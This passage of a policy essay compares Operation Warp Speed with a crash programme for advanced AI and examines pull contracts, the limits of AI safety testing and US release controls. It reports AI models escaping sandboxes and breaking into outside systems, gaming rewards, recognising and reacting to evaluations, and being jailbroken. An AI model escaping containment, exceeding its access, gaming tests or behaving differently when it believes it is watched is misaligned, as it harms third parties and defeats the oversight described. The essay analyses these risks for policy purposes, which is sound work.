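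Developers also use models internally before releasing them. Mills reports that an Anthropic mathematician used an unreleased version of the company's Claude model to present a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which mathematicians had sought for more than 150 years. Anthropic could benefit from the model without releasing it. A drug company gets no comparable benefit from an unauthorised vaccine, and it would break the law by vaccinating its own staff outside a trial.

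Using AI models inside a company can be valuable, but it can also create risks that a gate on public release alone would not address. A model that helps write its successor's training software could introduce mistakes that nobody notices. In its August 2026 report, the Institute for Progress warns that faster automated research could leave human oversight further behind. It also raises the possibility that a company's private models will become so much stronger than the public ones that the company gains unusual economic or political power.

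Finally, a model can cause harm while its developer is still training or testing it. In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped a sandbox, a closed computing environment meant to contain them, and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers (Fadilpašić, *OpenAI says its models escaped a sandbox and breached Hugging Face*, 2026). According to Mills, the models were unreleased. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) discusses misalignment in training and evaluation, in which the models pursued aims their developers did not intend. Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, have also reported security incidents, which the Institute for Progress cites as evidence that companies are already struggling to monitor and control new models.

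These incidents show that an untested model can do harm, unlike an unused vaccine. They do not show that every powerful model will escape, and no source here describes a catastrophe. But the Hugging Face break-in affected a company that had not agreed to take part in OpenAI's work. The Cutter polio vaccine of 1955 is a better medical comparison, because its live virus spread from vaccinated children to their relatives.

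More than two dozen sources told Mills about debates at OpenAI and Anthropic over models that were far more powerful than the public ones and that staff had found difficult or impossible to control in internal tests. Some wanted to keep future models for internal use only, and others wanted to stop training new ones. The sources are anonymous, so outsiders cannot check how common these views are. But Anthropic's spokesperson said on the record that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe." The company had delayed pre-training of one recent model to allow for more security.

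### Why the case for overspending breaks down

The usual economic defence of Operation Warp Speed rests on a comparison of two losses. D'Souza and colleagues draw it as a curve, which amounts to this sum:

total loss = expected harm from the unsolved problem + money spent

Spending more raises the second term but lowers the first, which is far larger in a pandemic. For a powerful AI model, the sum needs another term:

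total loss = expected harm from the unsolved problem + money spent + expected harm from the product before it passes its tests

Vaccine doses stored in a warehouse until testing is finished pose almost no risk, but an untested AI model may pose a large one, and that risk probably grows as the project becomes bigger and more hurried. A government that pushes AI too fast may cause the accident it was trying to avoid, whereas one that spends too much on vaccines wastes money.

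Backing several candidates also has a different effect. Each extra vaccine candidate improved the odds of at least one success, and a failure did no harm to the others. With dangerous models, one serious failure may be enough. Suppose that each of six separate projects has a 2 percent chance of a disastrous theft or escape, and that these chances are independent. The chance of at least one disaster is:

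1 − (1 − 0.02)⁶ = 11.4 percent

The 2 percent is invented, but whatever the exact figure, six projects are more likely than one to produce a useful model and also more likely to produce an accident. Running a single project would reduce the risk of an accident, but it would mean depending on one team's methods and judgement.

Some work could still overlap safely. A government could build secure data centres, develop tests and train inspectors at the same time, and would lose only money if it turned out not to need them. But training an advanced AI model and using it internally would have to wait until the secure laboratory was ready and each check was finished. The vaccine programme, by contrast, could build factories before it had test results.

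A developer has to do some training before there is a model to test, so the practical approach is to train in steps and test at each one. Hastings-Woodhouse notes that the companies' own safety policies in 2025 already set such intervals, based on "effective compute," which is computing power adjusted for improvements in method. OpenAI's policy required new tests at every doubling, Anthropic's at every fourfold increase and Google DeepMind's at every sixfold increase. Developing a model with 64 times the effective compute of its predecessor would therefore require six rounds of testing at OpenAI, three at Anthropic and two at DeepMind.

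More rounds of testing catch a dangerous ability sooner but take more time, and a crash programme has little to spare. Hastings-Woodhouse also recommends that staff report worrying abilities well before they reach the level that would stop the project. Without that margin, a model might pass one test comfortably and become dangerous before the next.

### When a rival's success is a threat

Moderna lost nothing important when Pfizer's vaccine worked. The two vaccines used similar technology, so Pfizer's result suggested that Moderna's would work too, and the US government still wanted both. There was some rivalry over prestige when Britain authorised Pfizer's vaccine first, but vaccinating people in Britain did not make Americans less safe.

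AI developers do fear one another's success. A company that falls behind may lose its customers and its best researchers, and the Institute for Progress expects competition to discourage spending on security and better monitoring. Hastings-Woodhouse points out that Anthropic's 2025 safety policy allowed the company to lower its safeguards if a less cautious developer was outpacing it. The vaccine makers could promise together to wait for phase 3 results because each lost little by waiting as long as the others waited too, but an AI company that pauses on its own has no assurance that its competitors will do the same.

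A single government project would remove this problem inside the United States, because everyone would work under the same thresholds for stopping. Hastings-Woodhouse regards this as a major advantage. But the project would create another problem, because the government would be judging a product it owned, as Russia's government did with Sputnik V.

Rivalry between countries would remain, and a national project might make it worse. Hendrycks and colleagues argue that a state close to dominance in AI threatens other states because it could lose control of its AI, which would endanger everyone, or keep control and become strong enough to impose its will on them. They therefore expect rivals to threaten sabotage, from secret cyberattacks on training runs to physical strikes on data centres. They call this situation "mutual assured AI malfunction," after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured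 destruction.

Governments may be less willing to bomb a data centre than this theory predicts. But even if a rival only sped up its own project, an American president would have a reason to skip the next test. That reason did not exist in 2020, because waiting for vaccine trials led to more deaths but did not give an enemy a weapon.

Hastings-Woodhouse wants a special team to plan for such crises, and wants the project's leaders to keep open the option of giving up the race. That option is much more useful if rivals can prove that they have stopped too, so verification technology looks like a better subject for a crash programme than AGI does. If China copied an American method for checking how chips are being used, both countries would be safer, just as they would be if both could make the same vaccine.

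The Institute for Progress's essay on shaping AI progress classes Operation Warp Speed as "defensive acceleration," which means speeding up the development of something that protects people from an existing danger. The essay contrasts this with the secrecy that the United States imposed on nuclear research, and says general-purpose AI is a different kind of technology from both. On this view, secure data centres are only partly defensive, because they protect whatever is inside them, including a model that should not have been built.

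### Could the government pay only for models that pass?

Supporters of the Warp Speed approach have a good reply to some of these objections. The government could sign a contract to buy AI services from any company whose model passed a set of safety tests, and pay nothing if it failed. Companies could then earn money from safety work. Pfizer's contract would be the one to copy, since the other vaccine companies were also paid for progress before authorisation.

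Such a contract needs a good test of safety. D'Souza and colleagues doubt that pull funding is feasible without a detailed product profile, and "safe advanced AI" does not have one. If the test is poor, the contract will reward companies for training their models to pass it, whether or not the models are safe. Models may also learn to game the test without companies intending it, because developers improve them by rewarding success at tasks, and Mills notes that more capable models have become better at gaming those rewards.

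A contract also has to compete with the company's other income. Pfizer could not legally sell its vaccine in the United States without authorisation, so the trial stood between it and all its American customers. An AI company might already be able to sell its new model to the public. Suppose that the model would bring in an extra $2 billion a month, and that three more months of safety work would raise its chance of passing the government's tests from 50 to 90 percent. The delay costs $6 billion in sales. The company gains by waiting only if:

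(0.9 − 0.5) × value of the contract > $6 billion

The contract must therefore be worth more than $15 billion, over seven times what the government first promised Pfizer. This calculation leaves out the cost of the safety work and any damage a failure would do to the company's reputation. If the law also banned public sales until the model passed, a company whose model failed would lose its other customers too, so a far smaller contract would be enough.

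A contract that pays for a finished model also has no effect on what happens during training. The government could pay in stages, as it did with Moderna, but make each payment depend on a safety condition. One payment might require proof that the company had secured its weights before training, and another might require an outside review before internal use. The cancellation clause in AstraZeneca's contract is a precedent for giving an independent regulator some financial leverage. Moderna's bonus for early authorisation would be a bad precedent, because a similar one would pay AI companies to hurry.

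The government could also pay companies to do less dangerous work. In its August 2026 report, the Institute for Progress suggests identifying which kinds of automated AI research carry severe risks and setting thresholds for them. A company that crossed a threshold would have incentives to move chips and staff into safety research or practical uses of existing models. Purchase contracts could supply some of those incentives. A buyer can describe a useful medical tool or a repaired piece of software much more precisely than a safe AGI, so contracts for such products may be the easiest form of pull funding to get right.

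All these contracts would be voluntary, so a company with enough money could decline them. Pfizer declined development money, but it still needed the FDA's permission to sell its vaccine.

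## Can an AI model be given anything like a phase 3 trial?

A government could buy only the AI models that pass a safety test, or ban those that fail, but either policy needs a good test. The phase 3 vaccine trials were informative for five main reasons. Each company tested a fixed product, used a measurable endpoint chosen beforehand, and included a comparison group. The volunteers were reasonably similar to the people who would later take the vaccine, and a vaccine cannot detect that it is in a trial and behave differently.

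AI developers and outside evaluators use several kinds of evidence. Capability tests measure what a model can do, such as finishing a hard programming task. Alignment tests examine what it tends to do, such as whether it breaks rules to finish a job. In randomised studies, researchers give some people an AI model and others only the internet, then compare how far each group gets with a task. In a staged release, the developer gives the model to a small group and watches what happens before widening access. A safety case, which Hastings-Woodhouse wants a government project to require, combines the other evidence into a structured argument.

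| Feature of a phase 3 trial | How far AI testing provided it in 2026 |
|---|---|
| Fixed product | Technically easy, but developers keep changing their models |
| Measurable endpoint settled beforehand | Yes in the best randomised studies, often unclear elsewhere |
| Comparison group | Yes in randomised studies |
| Subjects like the eventual users | Partly |
| Product that cannot notice the trial | No, for at least some of the strongest models |

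### A product that keeps changing

In one respect, an AI model is easier to hold fixed than a vaccine. Every copy of its weights is identical, so there is no equivalent of a contaminated batch from the Baltimore plant. A developer could freeze a model, test it for six months and then release the same file.

Commercial schedules rarely allow that. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates advanced AI models, tested Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 before its November release, but its published observations date from 23 September and describe an early snapshot. It judged the model a substantial step up from Anthropic's Fable 5.1 on tasks with checkable answers. An early snapshot is probably a fair guide to the finished model's abilities, but may be a worse guide to its behaviour, which later training can change.

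The weights are also only part of what people use. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) explains that Anthropic released one underlying model under two names, with looser safeguards on the Mythos version, mainly in biology and cybersecurity. A test of how easily people can misuse Fable therefore does not show how easily they can misuse Mythos. Evaluators sometimes switch off the safeguards to see what a model is capable of, which is sensible, but the result describes a version that most customers never get.

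### What would count as failing?

In the vaccine trials, the endpoint was the illness the vaccine was supposed to prevent. AI evaluators usually have to measure something less direct, such as whether a model has abilities that might help a terrorist, because waiting for a successful attack would be unacceptable.

It was clear before Pfizer's vaccine trial ended that 45 percent efficacy would be a failure, but it is often unclear how much ability is too much for an AI model. In one of Anthropic's biology exercises, teams of experts worked on difficult problems with Mythos 5.2. Graders estimated that reproducing the teams' work without the model would have taken 15 working days, compared with 8.4 days for work done with the earlier Claude Opus 5.5. No team's report scored more than 3 out of 10 for feasibility. Anthropic decided that the model had not crossed its next threshold for biological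 risk. Mowshowitz agreed, but complained that outsiders could not tell "what kind of higher number would have triggered the threshold."

A test can also be too easy to show where a model's abilities end. In June 2026, METR (2026) ran the earlier Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks, hoping to set a rough upper limit on the model's abilities. The model solved some tasks that no public model had solved before in METR's tests, and METR could not set the limit from these tasks alone. METR still judged that the model probably could not fully and reliably automate research projects lasting several weeks, but it based that judgement partly on past trends and on information from Anthropic.

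### A randomised trial with 153 novices

Randomised studies come closest to a phase 3 trial. These studies measure "uplift", which *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) defines as a change in human capability or performance attributable to AI access.

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public trial of this kind in a biology laboratory. The researchers randomly assigned 153 people with very little laboratory experience to two groups. One group of 77 had the internet and the leading AI models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the usual filters for dangerous requests, while the other 76 had only the internet. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, the participants worked alone on five tasks that modelled the laboratory work involved in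 making a virus.

The trial borrowed much of its design from medicine. The researchers registered their main endpoint, completion of all three core tasks, in advance. An independent statistician assigned the groups, and the staff who judged the results did not know who had used AI, though the participants themselves did. The researchers lowered the pass mark for one task after the trial ended, but before they learned which results belonged to which group.

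Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2 percent) completed the core tasks, as did five of the 76 without it (6.6 percent). Chance could easily explain the difference (P = 0.759). The ratio of the success rates was 0.79, with an uncertainty range from 0.24 to 2.62, so the result is compatible with AI either greatly reducing the success rate or more than doubling it.

Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 40 percent with AI and 19 percent without. Because so few people succeeded, the trial had only about a 36 percent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. Pfizer's trial avoided this problem by continuing until enough volunteers had fallen ill. An AI trial could likewise continue until enough people had succeeded, but at nine successes in eight weeks, that might take a very long time.

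Other results suggest that AI helped somewhat. The AI group had higher success rates on four of the five tasks and was ahead at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. In an analysis devised afterwards, they pooled the tasks and estimated about a 1.4-fold improvement on a typical task, with a range from 0.74 to 2.62. The trial is fairly good evidence that the models of mid-2025 did not turn novices into competent virologists, but much weaker evidence that they made no difference.

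Computer-based tests produced very different results. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, 2026) reports that novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as novices with only the internet. The novices with AI also beat experts on three of the four problem sets with expert scores. The study had 57 novices, according to *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026), which compares studies of this type. A regulator who had seen only the computer results would probably have overestimated what people could do in a laboratory.

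The laboratory result also dated quickly. Participants got access to OpenAI's new GPT-5 partway through the trial and to Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 four days before it ended, so the product under test changed during the trial. A review of the participants' conversations with the models, described in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, November 2026), found that the mid-2025 models had made several consequential mistakes that 2026 models no longer make. A repeat of the trial could therefore find a larger effect.

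One of the trial's co-authors, in an essay for METR (2026), put its cost at $1.9 million, which is cheap by the standards of Operation Warp Speed. Time was the bigger problem. A team of four needed more than a year to prepare and run the trial, whereas AI companies typically have days or a few weeks between finishing a model and releasing it. The essay proposes running large trials about every six months to check whether the quicker tests, which companies can run on every model, are still reliable.

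### Compared with what?

Unlike a placebo, the alternatives to a new AI model keep improving from one trial to the next. Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a small study that compared how well the company's new model, Beam, and an existing one, Kimi K3, helped a novice plan a biological attack. Reflection acknowledges that the study was not statistically significant and covered only one pathogen.

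Comparing a new model with an existing one makes sense if anyone can already get the existing one, because releasing the new model adds only the difference between the two. But small differences can add up over several releases. If each new model gives 10 percent more help than the last and regulators treat 10 percent as negligible, ten releases multiply the help by 1.1¹⁰, or about 2.6, without any model failing the trial. A comparison with the internet alone would reveal the accumulated change, so a good trial would include both comparisons.

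### The people who matter most

About four-fifths of the participants in the laboratory trial were undergraduates, and all lived close enough to Boston to attend five days a week. A regulator wants a broadly typical group for a vaccine trial, because the vaccine's benefit depends on how well most people do. But with misuse, even if 99.9 percent of users learn nothing dangerous, the remaining 0.1 percent may include the one person who causes a disaster.

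That person may be an expert. METR warns in its essay that trials with teams of experts will be much harder, because experts are difficult to recruit and nobody has a simple way to score original research. A criminal group also has longer than eight weeks to learn how to use a model. About 40 percent of the AI group in the laboratory trial never uploaded a picture for advice, and Zhang found that AI models working alone often outperformed the novices using them. More practised users would probably get more out of the same model.

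Hong and colleagues made the laboratory work easier in some ways than it would be for a real attacker. They provided a fully equipped laboratory, simplified some tasks and did not ask participants to obtain materials. Nobody knows whether these advantages outweigh the participants' inexperience with AI, so the results could overstate or understate the real risk.

### When the model suspects a test

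Evaluation awareness is an AI model's recognition that it may be under test. Good behaviour in a test may then be a poor guide to behaviour in use, as a driver may keep to the speed limit only near a camera.

In an extreme case, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tested a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 and found that in 96 percent of runs, the model considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation. The figure comes from research that AISI described in December in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), and it also appears in a Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026).

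A model can consider the possibility of a test, dismiss it and carry on, so the 96 percent figure does not mean that the model behaved differently in those runs, let alone that it concealed bad intentions. The figure also comes from one test, so it does not show how often the model suspects it is being tested while helping an ordinary customer.

In 1,000 such runs, only about 40 would contain no written thought of a test, which leaves very little evidence about how the model behaves when it suspects nothing. Even if it behaved perfectly in all 40, its rate of bad behaviour when unsuspecting could still be as high as about 7 percent. The 40 runs might also be unusual in other ways, and a model can recognise a test without writing anything about it.

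Anthropic has used tools that read a model's internal activity to look for suspicions of being tested that the model doesn't write down. In 43 percent of Mythos 5.2's automated audit transcripts, these readings linked the model's awareness of a test to a concrete choice it made, compared with 36 percent for Opus 5.5. In the LessWrong post *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) objects that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of whether this awareness made the model's behaviour better or worse, or by how much. This is a good objection, because a model that always notices tests but behaves the same would be much safer than one that rarely notices but changes its behaviour when it does.

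A model can also behave worse when it suspects it is being tested. In 2026, AISI gave Claude Mythos 5 a hacking exercise on a simulated network but left it connected to the internet. In nine of 43 runs, the model took actions outside the exercise that affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour in UK AISI's July 2026 Security* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) recreated the exercise and found that the model often concluded on poor grounds that the people it was attacking were part of the simulation.

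The mistaken belief only partly excused Mythos 5, which also frequently attacked in situations where, if asked directly, it would say that an attack would harm real people. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore advise evaluators to treat bad behaviour as important evidence even when the model suspects a simulation. Good behaviour is harder to accept as evidence in that case, because it might be only a response to the test. Newer models did better, but Anthropic and AISI disagreed about whether the cause was better training or evaluation awareness, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026).

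This uncertainty has already led at least one outside evaluator to decline to assess the alignment of an advanced model, because the model mentioned being tested so often, according to *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026). Reducing the number of mentions may not solve the problem. *Not All Eval-Awareness Is Equal* (2026) argues that different suspicions affect behaviour differently, so a single overall rate is a poor target. For example, a model that takes a dangerous request for a test of its abilities may be more willing to comply. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026), which reports experiments on 37 openly available models, likewise warns that safety claims can mislead unless they specify which kind of awareness was measured.

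### Three million clean trials

Suppose a government wants to show by testing alone that a model causes a severe failure less than once in a million uses. The rule of three, which set the limits on what the vaccine trials could detect, also gives the number of tests required for 95 percent confidence:

n ≈ 3 ÷ p = 3 ÷ 0.000001 = 3,000,000

All three million trials must be representative of real use, and none may fail. A single failure raises the required number to about 4.7 million. If evaluators miss half of the failures, they need six million trials with no detected failure. UK AISI treats its counts of cheating by models as lower bounds because its automated monitor may miss some cases.

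A large company could easily run three million short conversations, but checking them is harder. A person who spent one minute on each would need 50,000 hours, or about 25 years of full-time work, so other AI models would have to do most of the checking.

Deciding what counts as a representative trial is harder still. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real companies' systems during hacking tests. The prompts stated that the models were in a simulation with no internet connection, but a set-up mistake had connected them. Anthropic found three cases in a search of about 141,000 transcripts, then a fourth in a set it had missed. It later scanned about 481 million transcripts of many kinds and found no others as serious.

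| Transcripts counted | Number | Incidents | Apparent rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI's hacking exercise with Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 1 in 5 |
| Anthropic's first search of hacking tests | about 141,000 | 3 | 1 in 47,000 |
| Anthropic's later, wider scan | about 481 million | 4 | 1 in 120 million |

These rates come from different models and exercises and use different definitions of an incident, so averaging them would be misleading. They show how much the result depends on what evaluators count. The last rate looks far better than one in a million, but most of the 481 million transcripts behind it were poor tests of whether a model would break into anybody's systems. A model cannot do that without an internet connection, and only about 2 percent of the transcripts contained enough signs of internet access for Anthropic to examine them more closely.

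Even three million well-chosen trials would be less reassuring for an AI model than for a vaccine, because the copies of a model are identical. If evaluators ran 1,000 scenarios 3,000 times each, they would have three million trials but only 1,000 different situations. Even if none produced a failure, the share of situations that are dangerous could still be as high as about one in 330.

Identical copies of an AI model can also fail together. A vaccine reaction that affects one person in a million usually appears as scattered cases, so doctors can warn everyone else after the first few. If a sentence on a popular website triggers a fault in an AI model, every copy that reads the page may fail on the same day.

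Users change too, partly in response to the model. They find new uses for it, connect it to new tools and tell one another how to get around its safeguards. Even a representative sample of last month's requests may miss the rare ones that an attacker will search for. The failure rate therefore depends on the users as well as the model.

Finally, each update weakens the earlier evidence. A developer that could run 50,000 representative trials a day would need 60 days to reach three million. If it updated the model every two months, it would finish testing each version just as the next one replaced it. Results from the old version would still be informative if the change was small, but the developer would need other evidence that it was small.

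### Staged release and safety cases

A staged release is the most natural way to collect millions of representative trials. If early customers use a model 100,000 times a day, it reaches three million uses in a month. Real tasks also give the model fewer signs that it is being tested. However, a staged release usually has no randomised comparison group, and failures can harm real people.

The developer must also decide how long to monitor the model before giving more people access. The FDA could defend two months of follow-up because regulators had decades of records showing when vaccine side effects begin. Advanced AI models have no comparable record. A first month without problems is weak evidence against a fault that appears only when the model gets new tools or a particular kind of task.

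No single test is sufficient, so developers combine several in safety cases. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) sets out eight main claims about misalignment. One is that a severe, widespread and still unknown misalignment is "very unlikely". Anthropic supports this claim with its experience of earlier models, experiments with deliberately bad training, an analysis of how it trained the current models, and its alignment tests. Another claim is that safeguards are "somewhat likely" to prevent a catastrophe even if such a misalignment exists.

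Two layers of protection are much better than one if they fail independently. For example, if a model had a hypothetical 5 percent chance of hidden misalignment and its safeguards had a 40 percent chance of failing, the combined risk would be 2 percent (0.05 × 0.4). But a model that can hide its aims from evaluators may also be good at evading safeguards. If the safeguards failed whenever the model had hidden misalignment, the risk would still be 5 percent. Anthropic's report lists as a limitation that evaluation awareness may be more common than the company believes, which would weaken several parts of the argument at once.

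Outside review of the argument was useful but limited. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) reviewed the August argument for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They call their review "relatively lightweight" and worked only from the company's report, whereas a vaccine regulator also inspects the factory. Anthropic could have vetoed publication, although it made no redactions and the reviewers did not change any conclusions. They expect future reviews to have different terms.

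### How much the advantages of software help

AI testing has advantages over vaccine testing. A company can repeat most tests cheaply, often overnight, and compare a model's answers to thousands of versions of the same question. This works well for failures that are fairly common and easy to recognise, such as insecure code, false medical advice or compliance with familiar dangerous requests, and makes it practical to test every update for them.

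The most realistic tests are harder to repeat. After its hacking exercise affected real people, UK AISI stopped its highest-risk cyber evaluations while it tightened internet access and added live monitoring. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) reported around the start of October that the institute could resume most evaluation work. Repeating a test also cannot correct its bias. If a model recognises every time that it is being tested, a million more runs will mostly show how it behaves when it recognises a test.

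Inspecting a model's internal activity could help with that problem. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* cites work by Hua and colleagues in which changing this activity reduced the model's test-related behaviour and made its answers more like those in ordinary use. If the method proves reliable, it would be the closest equivalent to blinding the product. Anthropic has also developed a way to translate some of a model's internal processing into ordinary language. In *Dominating AI Requires Understanding AI*, Frazier and Rozenshtein (2026) consider this promising for safety but note that it needs a lot of computing power. They want more public funding for the science of testing.

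These methods can provide evidence of a hidden problem, but nobody has shown that they would find every one. Some other forms of oversight are getting harder. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill et al., 2026) reports that many of the properties that let monitors catch a misbehaving model are weakening, some faster than AISI had expected.

A company can also withdraw access to a model quickly, which a doctor cannot do with an injection. METR's essay relies on this advantage. If a model is available only through its developer's servers, and a later trial shows that it helps too much with something dangerous, the developer can tighten its safeguards. A few months of somewhat higher risk may be tolerable when misuse is unlikely. The essay adds that good safeguards take months to develop, so a company should have them ready before a trial shows they are needed.

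This argument does not apply once a model's weights are published or stolen. It also does not apply to harm that is complete before anyone notices, such as a successful attack on a power grid, or to dangerous knowledge that a user has already gained. Withdrawing a model from the public also does not reduce the risks of using it inside the company that developed it.

Some hazards can already be measured. For example, evaluators can time how long a skilled tester takes to find a "universal jailbreak", a general way around a model's safety rules. The UK government reported that this time rose from minutes to several hours between two generations of models, about a 40-fold increase. A contract or law could set a minimum for such a measure in advance, as the FDA did for vaccine efficacy. But several hours is not long for a determined attacker, and testers at the UK's AI Security Institute could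 still get past the safeguards of every system they tried.

Existing tests are most useful for harms that are frequent, visible and reversible, which probably includes most of what goes wrong in everyday use. A staged release can also reveal somewhat rarer failures, if each failure is small enough to tolerate. The tests do not show whether a model would cause a rare catastrophe, whether it would behave differently once it was confident that nobody was testing it, or what a skilled group could do with it after months of practice. A vaccine trial also misses very rare harms, but those harms affect one patient at a time, and doctors can stop giving the vaccine.

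## Who in the United States could stop an AI model that fails its tests?

A test protects people only if someone can act on a bad result. In 2020, nobody could lawfully distribute a COVID-19 vaccine to the public until the FDA allowed it. As of December 2026, no federal law requires an AI model to pass a safety test before its release. The government's testers cannot block a release, but the developer can hold a model back, the Commerce Department can restrict access to it under export-control law, and the White House can ask the company to wait.

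### The 30-day window

The main federal testing scheme comes from an order that President Trump signed on 2 June 2026. The text, in the Federal Register's *Executive Order 14409* (2026), sets out how the scheme should work:

1. The Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency develop classified tests of how well AI models can hack.
2. The director of the NSA, the Defense Department's codebreaking and electronic intelligence agency, decides how capable a model must be to count as a "covered frontier model."
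3. A developer can ask whether a model it is building is covered. If it is, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to "trusted partners," such as companies that run critical infrastructure.
4. The developer and the government choose those partners together.

Developers take part voluntarily, and the order says it does not authorise any mandatory licence or permit for releasing AI models. But Breaking Defense (2026) reported that developers cannot opt out of the NSA's assessment and that the agency may not tell them the result. The law firm Ropes & Gray's *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026) highlights the choice of an intelligence agency to make the final decision, rather than a civilian body such as the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST).

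The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) warns that the scheme could miss dangerous models if major developers decline to take part, if officials define "covered" too narrowly, or if the review is too short. A thirty-day review is about half as long as the time novices spent in the laboratory trial of AI's help with biology.

The tests also measure only hacking ability, so they would not show whether a model deceives its users or helps someone make a pathogen. The 30 days are counted back from a planned release, so the order puts no check on internal deployment, where a model may already be doing important work.

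Officials finished the detailed framework by 3 August and arranged to discuss it with AI companies the next day, but would not describe its contents, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*. Only weeks earlier, AI agents had broken into companies' systems, according to Stanciuc (2026) in *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers*. The White House did not plan to publish the framework, according to Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026). The framework does not restrict open models after their release, when anyone can download their weights.

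The framework was still unpublished on 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. It was still unpublished on 13 October, when Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, listed the models it covers among the things outsiders could not establish. Despite a September agreement with the Protect Democracy Project, a non-profit that had sued for key documents, the administration has also refused to hand them over, as The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reported.

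### How the government stopped a model in June

Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public on 9 June. It gave Mythos 5, the same underlying model with fewer safeguards, to a small group of organisations for defensive security work. Three days later the Commerce Department ordered the company to cut off every foreign national, including its own foreign employees. Anthropic could not reliably tell which users were foreign, so within hours it withdrew both models from everyone (Rozenshtein, 2026, *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*).

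The government did not publish the order, its reasons or its legal basis. According to Just Security, the most likely authority is the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which lets the department privately inform a company that it needs an export licence. Rozenshtein, a law professor, writes that nobody had enforced export controls on access to an AI model before.

The two sides disagreed about how serious the problem was. Amazon researchers had found a jailbreak that made Fable 5 identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, write code showing how to exploit one. David Sacks, formerly the White House's chief adviser on AI, said the jailbreak enabled the "operability of a cyber weapon" and that Anthropic had refused to fix it or withdraw the model. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) gives a much milder account. In the company's tests of other models, several weaker ones found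 the same vulnerabilities, and all of them could write the same code, including its small Haiku 4.5. Anthropic had a strong interest in reaching that conclusion, but the government has not published evidence that would let outsiders judge between the two accounts.

Anthropic then trained a new filter that, by its own figures, blocks the technique in more than 99 percent of cases, but also blocks harmless programming requests more often. The department lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day. Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* (2026) called the resulting arrangement for reviewing models "ad hoc."

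So the federal government can stop a model very quickly. But export control is a poor substitute for a release gate, because it concerns who gets a product and where they come from. If Anthropic had been able to check nationality, it could have obeyed the order while selling the same model to every American. It is also unclear whether using a model over the internet counts as an export. In January the House of Representatives passed a bill to extend the law to remote access, which suggests many lawmakers thought the existing law did not cover it.

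On 26 June, at the government's request, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of approved partners instead of making the general release it had planned. The administration cleared a broad release on 8 July, according to the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*.

OpenAI agreed to wait, so no court had to decide whether the government could have forced it to. A separate Just Security analysis of the June order argued that judges would quickly block a compulsory permit scheme with no plausible basis in statute. But a company may not want to test that argument in court when it has just seen a competitor lose its best product for almost three weeks.

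Critics on the left and the right drew the same conclusion. The Center for American Progress, a progressive think tank, calls the scheme voluntary "in name only." The centre-right Foundation for American Innovation complains in *What Should Be Done* (2026) that nobody, including the administration, knows what a company must do to get approval.

### The civilian testers

The Commerce Department also has a testing body, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which is part of NIST. On 5 May 2026, CAISI announced agreements to test models from Google, Microsoft and xAI before release. It had already renegotiated older agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026). The department later deleted the web page about the three new agreements without explanation. The Next Web's *The US Commerce Department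 deletes website details* notes that the deletion did not mean the testing had stopped.

CAISI soon lost much of its public role. On 9 June, Amrith Ramkumar reported in *The Wall Street Journal* that the White House was reining in the unit as national-security concerns grew. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* cites that article's unnamed sources as saying that officials had told CAISI to pause its public reports on AI models while they put the June order into effect. But CAISI kept testing, and it examined Fable 5's old and new safeguards during the June dispute.

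Senator Ted Budd then wrote to two White House officials about the reported order to stop publishing, and his office released the letter on 30 June (Senator Budd's office, *CAISI Letter*, 2026). One of its arguments is strategic, and credits the centre with publicly comparing Chinese models with American ones and publishing research on security vulnerabilities. A government that wants other countries to prefer American models is worse off when its own testers stop publishing.

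The silence also made the Fable 5 dispute harder to settle. Anthropic wrote that CAISI's researchers agreed its safeguards were "extraordinarily strong." That would have been useful support if CAISI had published it with the evidence, but the public heard it from Anthropic, the company under test.

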